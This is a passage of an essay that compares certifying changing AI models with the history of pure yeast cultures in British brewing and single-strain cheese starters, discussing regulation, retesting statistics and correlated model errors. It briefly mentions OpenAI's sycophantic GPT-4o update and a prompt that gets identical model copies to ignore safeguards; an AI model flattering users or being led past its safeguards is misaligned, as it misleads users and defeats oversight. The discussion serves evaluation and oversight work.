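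SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. Large developers decide for themselves whether a modification is substantial, but they must explain publicly how they decide. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they do not have to obtain a certificate from those evaluators.

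The US federal framework is harder to assess. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer could change a model substantially in 30 days, and without that information outsiders cannot tell whether officials record the exact version they test or check that the developer releases the same one.

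None of these rules requires a developer to give customers a hash or another reliable way to tell which configuration an assessment covered. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the EU's approach assumes an audit stays informative until someone declares a change. That assumption holds only if developers notice and declare every change that matters. Anthropic, for example, could not have declared its 2025 infrastructure bugs before it traced them.

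### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law offers a way to certify a product that its maker expects to change. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

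In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan for changes, in three parts. The first describes each planned change, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and introduce the update, and what performance the new version must reach. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. The manufacturer may not release a new version under the plan if it misses its performance target. Changes outside the plan go through the usual rules.

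The FDA approves both the device and a procedure for updating it. It has examined the first version, but it may not see the test results for the fifth before that version reaches patients. The manufacturer tests later versions itself, though it can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. A pass mark for sycophancy, fixed in advance, could have stopped OpenAI from releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

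Similarly, when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the EU AI Act does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the developer specified them in advance for the first assessment.

Such a plan suits a product with a narrow purpose. For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, the manufacturer can collect images with known diagnoses and measure how many fractures each version misses. A plan could still work for a pharmacy assistant, which has a broader purpose, because pharmacists can agree on what counts as a safe answer about two medicines. People also use a general-purpose model to write software, discuss politics and find comfort after a death, and nobody can set a pass mark for every use. An auditor could approve a plan for the pharmacy's use of the model but would have little basis for approving one for the model as a whole.

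### Whether every change needs a new certificate

The best argument for recertifying after every change is that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which changes are harmless. Anthropic did not foresee the problems caused by its prompt change in Claude Code, and OpenAI did not foresee those caused by its GPT-4o update. A developer that decides which changes are too small to report is also judging its own work, which certification is supposed to prevent.

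But recertifying everything would be very expensive. If each new backend identifier had required a certificate, the dated GPT-4.1 snapshot would have needed one about every nine hours. Delay can also do harm. A filter that blocks a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards should not have to wait two weeks for an auditor. Developers might also save up changes and submit them together, which would make it harder to trace a fault to its cause.

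Repeated testing also produces more wrong results. Suppose the auditor requires 3,000 safe answers out of 3,000, and the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the certificate demands. The model passes with probability

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 74%

If a model has a 74% chance of passing each time it is tested, and ten successive changes leave its failure rate the same, it has about a 5% chance (0.74^10) of passing after every change. The developer would almost certainly see a good version rejected at least once.

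The opposite error occurs if the developer may keep submitting versions until one passes. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The auditor therefore has to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and to use new questions each time so that the developer cannot train the model on the old ones.

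The stronger case is for matching the extent of the retest to the change. New weights need the full test because they can alter any answer, and so does a changed system prompt, since a single sentence in it can affect every answer. A filter that affects 2% of answers calls for a test of those answers. For a change of hardware or serving software that should affect only rounding, the developer can compare the model's probabilities on fixed questions with those stored before the change, and call in the auditor if they differ by more than an agreed margin.

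The certificate would list these rules, the configuration and the test date. It should expire after a fixed period even if the developer reports no changes, since customers' questions change and some faults go unnoticed. Six months would match the interval in the EU's code. A pharmacy could reasonably ask for a shorter period when new medicines come into wide use, much as a brewer had reason to test more often in the months when the air was full of wild yeast.

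## What is lost by relying on one strain

If testing is expensive and every change requires a new test, a pharmacy has good reason to use only one model that passes. Continental brewers did much the same with a single pure strain of yeast. British brewers tried it too, but most gave it up, so one pure strain evidently did not suit every kind of beer.

### The trials at Burton

In 1885 Brown sent a colleague, G. H. Morris, to Copenhagen to learn Hansen's technique, then installed one of Hansen's propagation plants at Burton. Each week the brewers pitched about 50 barrels of a brew with a pure culture and the rest with the brewery's ordinary yeast. They kept sample casks of both under the same conditions and compared them frequently. The trials lasted eight or nine years and covered several strains.

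On average, the pure-yeast beers were no better in flavour, clarity or general quality. Unless the brewers added malt extract, they also took longer to come into condition, which means to ferment a little further in the cask until lively. Lloyd Hind wrote in a 1940 textbook, summarised in *Yeast circa 1900* (2008), that the beers also aged badly. He advised against pure yeast for any beer that a brewery meant to keep for more than six weeks after filling the casks.

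Brown gives no figures, but the trial was better designed than most that favoured pure yeast. Both beers came from the same wort, and the comparison lasted for years.

Brown came to think that pure yeast solved a problem British breweries rarely had, which was contaminated pitching yeast. He developed a test that could detect one wild cell in 5,000, used it on pitching yeast from many breweries, and found distinct traces of wild yeast in only a few samples. In Copenhagen, repitching had let wild yeast build up, but in Brown's laboratory the brewing yeast crowded it out. A mixture with one wild cell for every ten brewing cells had only one for every 40 after four fermentations. Brown concluded that wild yeast usually got into British beer from the air or from dirty vessels and pipes, which a pure pitching yeast could not prevent.

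Brown also thought a single cell was a poor sample of a brewer's yeast. A brewer relies on the average qualities of an enormous number of slightly different cells, so a culture grown from one of them will behave a little differently. Brown preferred to grow the whole yeast in wort with 0.1% tartaric acid, which removed the main spoilage bacterium without changing the yeast's character. Hansen had warned that acid favours wild yeast, but Brown found no such effect with the common British species.

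### The yeast that a pure culture left out

The Danish brewing scientist Niels Hjelte Claussen had another explanation. He wrote in a 1904 patent application, *Manufacture of english beers or malt liquors*, that British breweries had tried pure yeast many times and had always abandoned it. He spread sediment from old bottles, such as Bass's pale ale and Guinness's stout, in gelatine. Ordinary yeast formed visible specks after about three days. Several days later a second set appeared, which grew slowly and stayed small. Claussen named this organism *Brettanomyces*, or British fungus. It made beer more acid and produced the aromas of old English ale and stout.

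*Koch's postulates in your pint* (2011) quotes a simple test from Claussen's 1904 paper, in which he added a few drops of a *Brettanomyces* culture to a bottle of pasteurised beer and kept it at 75 to 80 °F (24 to 27 °C). Within 10 to 14 days, the beer had an "unmistakable English character". A pure culture had produced the effect on demand, which was the kind of proof Pasteur had for vinegar.

At least two people had isolated similar yeasts earlier but had not published, one at a St Petersburg brewery in 1889 and one at Guinness in 1899. R. B. Gilliland described their work in a 1961 article quoted in *When was Brettanomyces discovererd?* (2013). He added that these yeasts can ferment large carbohydrates that brewing yeast cannot, and that bottled export beers depended on this for their fizz. The malt extract in Brown's trials probably helped because its enzymes break these carbohydrates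 into sugars that brewing yeast can use.

A culture grown from one cell of brewing yeast cannot contain *Brettanomyces*. A laboratory that found *Brettanomyces* in a brewery's yeast would have reported it as contamination, although the beer's flavour depended on it. The laboratories' usual spore test would have missed it because, according to Claussen, it forms no spores.

Claussen's discovery of *Brettanomyces* explains the flavour of stock ale, which breweries matured for months or years, better than it explains the trials at Burton. Brown's sample casks all stood under similar conditions. If *Brettanomyces* usually came from the casks or pipes, as Brown believed of wild yeast in general, the pure-yeast beer should have picked it up too. That beer may then have conditioned more slowly for another reason, such as lacking some of the strains in the ordinary yeast.

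### Where one strain was enough

Claussen advised brewers to carry out the main fermentation with one pure yeast and then add a pure culture of *Brettanomyces*, about 125 cubic centimetres per barrel, rather than go back to accidental mixtures. They could pasteurise the beer between the two steps so that nothing else would grow in it. He had compared seven cultures from British and Irish beers and preferred two, one from a strong Burton ale and one from an Irish stout. Hansen accepted that British stock beers needed his system in this "more complicated form".

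By then, however, demand for stock ale had almost disappeared. Most British drinkers wanted running beer, which breweries sold young, and Anderson considers a single strain perfectly suitable for it. Hind made the same point in a 1924 article that *Pure yeast culture* (2020) quotes. The only trials he knew of had involved beers that needed a second fermentation. Most breweries now wanted to prevent one, so he urged them to try pure yeast again.

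Few British breweries used pure yeast cultures before the 1960s, when the cultures began to spread widely. The delay is weak evidence against the method, because British breweries were slow to adopt most new technology in those years. Anderson reports that the industry spent about 0.003% of its turnover on research in the late 1930s.

Some breweries still do well with a mixture of yeasts. Good Beer Hunting's *Taming the Wildflowers* describes how Harvey's, in Sussex, discovered that its yeast was a mixture. In 2000 Harvey's shipped a strong stout to New York after nine months of conditioning, and the importer was delighted with the taste. By July, corks were rising out of the bottles in the head brewer's office. The brewery held the next batch in a tank for a year, and a violent second fermentation began after nine months.

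Harvey's yeast contained a second species, *Debaryomyces hansenii*, which the brewery's own laboratory had never detected. It grows only after many months, when the main yeast is exhausted, so it doesn't grow in Harvey's other beers. The mixture had made consistent bitter for decades and gave the stout much of its depth, but Harvey's could not plan for the second fermentation until it knew about the second yeast.

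### When a virus meets a single strain

A single strain can also fail all at once. The best example comes from cheesemaking, because no known virus spreads through a yeast culture by bursting its cells.

Cheesemakers add a starter, a culture of bacteria that turn the sugar in milk into lactic acid. Until the early 1930s, most starters were mixtures that changed each time someone regrew them. Hugh Whitehead and his colleagues at New Zealand's Dairy Research Institute wanted cheese without defects, made in a predictable time. According to Dairy Science and Food Technology's *Discovery of bacteriophages for lactococci*, they isolated single strains that made good Cheddar and introduced pasteurisation to kill unwanted bacteria in the milk. This worked very well at first, but then some starters suddenly stopped producing acid, and cheesemakers began to speak of "dead vats".

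In 1935 Whitehead and a colleague named Cox found the cause, a bacteriophage. This is a virus that multiplies inside a bacterium, bursts it and goes on to infect others. Suppose each burst cell releases 100 viruses and every one of them finds a new cell. After seven rounds, one virus has become

100^7 = 10¹⁴

which is as many as the bacteria in a vat of 10,000 litres with ten million per millilitre.

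Each kind of bacteriophage attacks only certain strains, so some of the bacteria in a mixed starter would probably have survived and kept making acid. The bacteria that naturally live in milk could also have made acid, but pasteurisation had killed them. The New Zealanders had removed both backups in making their cheese more consistent.

A 1942 paper, *The problem of bacteriophage in cheese making*, reports that New Zealand's factories still used single strains for almost all their cheese, despite heavy losses. The Institute had begun to find less sensitive strains by June 1935, according to The Press' *Cheese Making Problem* (1935). The Institute also prevented many failures by growing the starter from a larger dose of bacteria and keeping airborne viruses out.

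Dairy Foods' *Fend off bacteriophage in cheese plants* describes another defence, which is to rotate blends of strains. The cheesemaker uses one blend for a limited number of vats, then switches to an entirely different one. Viruses that have built up on the first blend cannot attack all the strains in the next. The cheesemaker decides when to switch by measuring the viruses in the whey.

Copies of an AI model share weaknesses in the same way. If someone finds a prompt that gets one copy to ignore its safeguards, that prompt will work about as often on every other copy with the same serving configuration. Switching to another model would help only if the same prompt did not work on it.

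### How often different models make the same mistake

Ordinary errors matter more to most customers than attacks do. Suppose every pharmacy's model gives a wrong answer to 1% of questions, and a customer who doubts an answer asks a second pharmacy. If the two models make mistakes independently, the second pharmacy will correct a wrong answer 99 times in 100, but if both pharmacies use the same model, the second will usually repeat the mistake.

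Models from different developers make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so errors may become more correlated as models improve.

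Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some confident mistakes in a small sample of 46 questions, and lists flawed questions as a possible cause alongside similar training data. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the same answer may both be right even though they are marked wrong.

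Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms fill the same kind of job and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is reasonable, because some applicants did not suit the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge is unlikely to do better at the next firm. Kim and colleagues cite a counterargument from Peng and Garg that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those whom the firms favour have more offers to choose from.

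### Whether several models are better than one

One way to use several models is to let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one statement relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts it. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about this many independent votes:

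*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *φ*)

On the main set of questions, *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

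*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often was not.

| Trial | Number of models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, third set | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

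The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. The nine models averaged 67.5% on Kohli's main set, so the vote did better than a model picked at random would on average. Voting therefore gives some protection to a pharmacy that cannot tell which model is best, but a pharmacy that has tested the models on its own questions will often do better using the one that scored highest.

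A second model is more useful for checking the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study what they call false agreement, when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

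In tests of 15 models, the error correlation *ρ* averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. These figures come from simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity, but errors in the models' written answers were correlated to a similar degree.

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula gives 9.8% false agreement within a family and 8.2% across families. Cutting both models' error rates to 15% would help more than mixing families, reducing false agreement to 6.8% even within a family. In measurements, mixing families helped less than the formula predicts, lowering false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raising it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

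But the second model still catches many errors. In the example with 20%, a model from another family rejects 59% of the false claims that the first accepts, and one from the same family rejects 51%. A second copy of the same model would reject almost none. The pharmacy could send every disagreement to a pharmacist, whereas a vote would hide the disagreement and might give the wrong answer.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then as consistent as those of two models that are right.

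Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any system picking one of several models' answers cannot have an accuracy above 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions on which all the models fail. In tests on programming tasks, *β* was 7.9%, so even perfect selection would have reached only 92.1%. Chen concludes that the gains come from combining models that fail on different questions, and that adding models does not help by itself.

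Claussen chose his second culture because it did something that brewing yeast could not. Similarly, the most useful addition for the pharmacy may be a database of drug interactions that pharmacists maintain, rather than another language model. The database would probably share fewer of the model's errors, though both could repeat a mistake from the same medical literature.

### What is easier with identical copies

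Faults are easier to find when everyone uses the same model. The model in the earlier example answers a million questions a day and fails on one in ten million, or about once every ten days. If 20 different models split those questions equally and each had its own equally rare fault, the total number of failures would be the same. But each fault would appear only about once every 200 days, and people would have 20 faults to find.

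A fault is also easier to study if the model stays the same. Dairy Science and Food Technology notes that single-strain starters made it easier to discover the bacteriophage and develop ways to control it. In a mixture, the virus might only have slowed acid production, which has many possible causes. Similarly, Järviniemi and colleagues could resume the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise in simulation because they still had access to the same version of Mythos 5.

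Once a developer has a remedy, it can take about a day to replace every copy it runs, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A brewing laboratory that discovered a fault in a strain would have had to persuade each brewery to replace its yeast. A developer that publishes its weights has a similar problem, because it cannot replace the copies others have downloaded.

The same central control lets a bad update spread just as quickly, which happened with OpenAI's. A developer can reduce this risk by first moving a small share of customers to the new model and comparing its results with the old model's for several weeks, much as Brown did with his 50 barrels.
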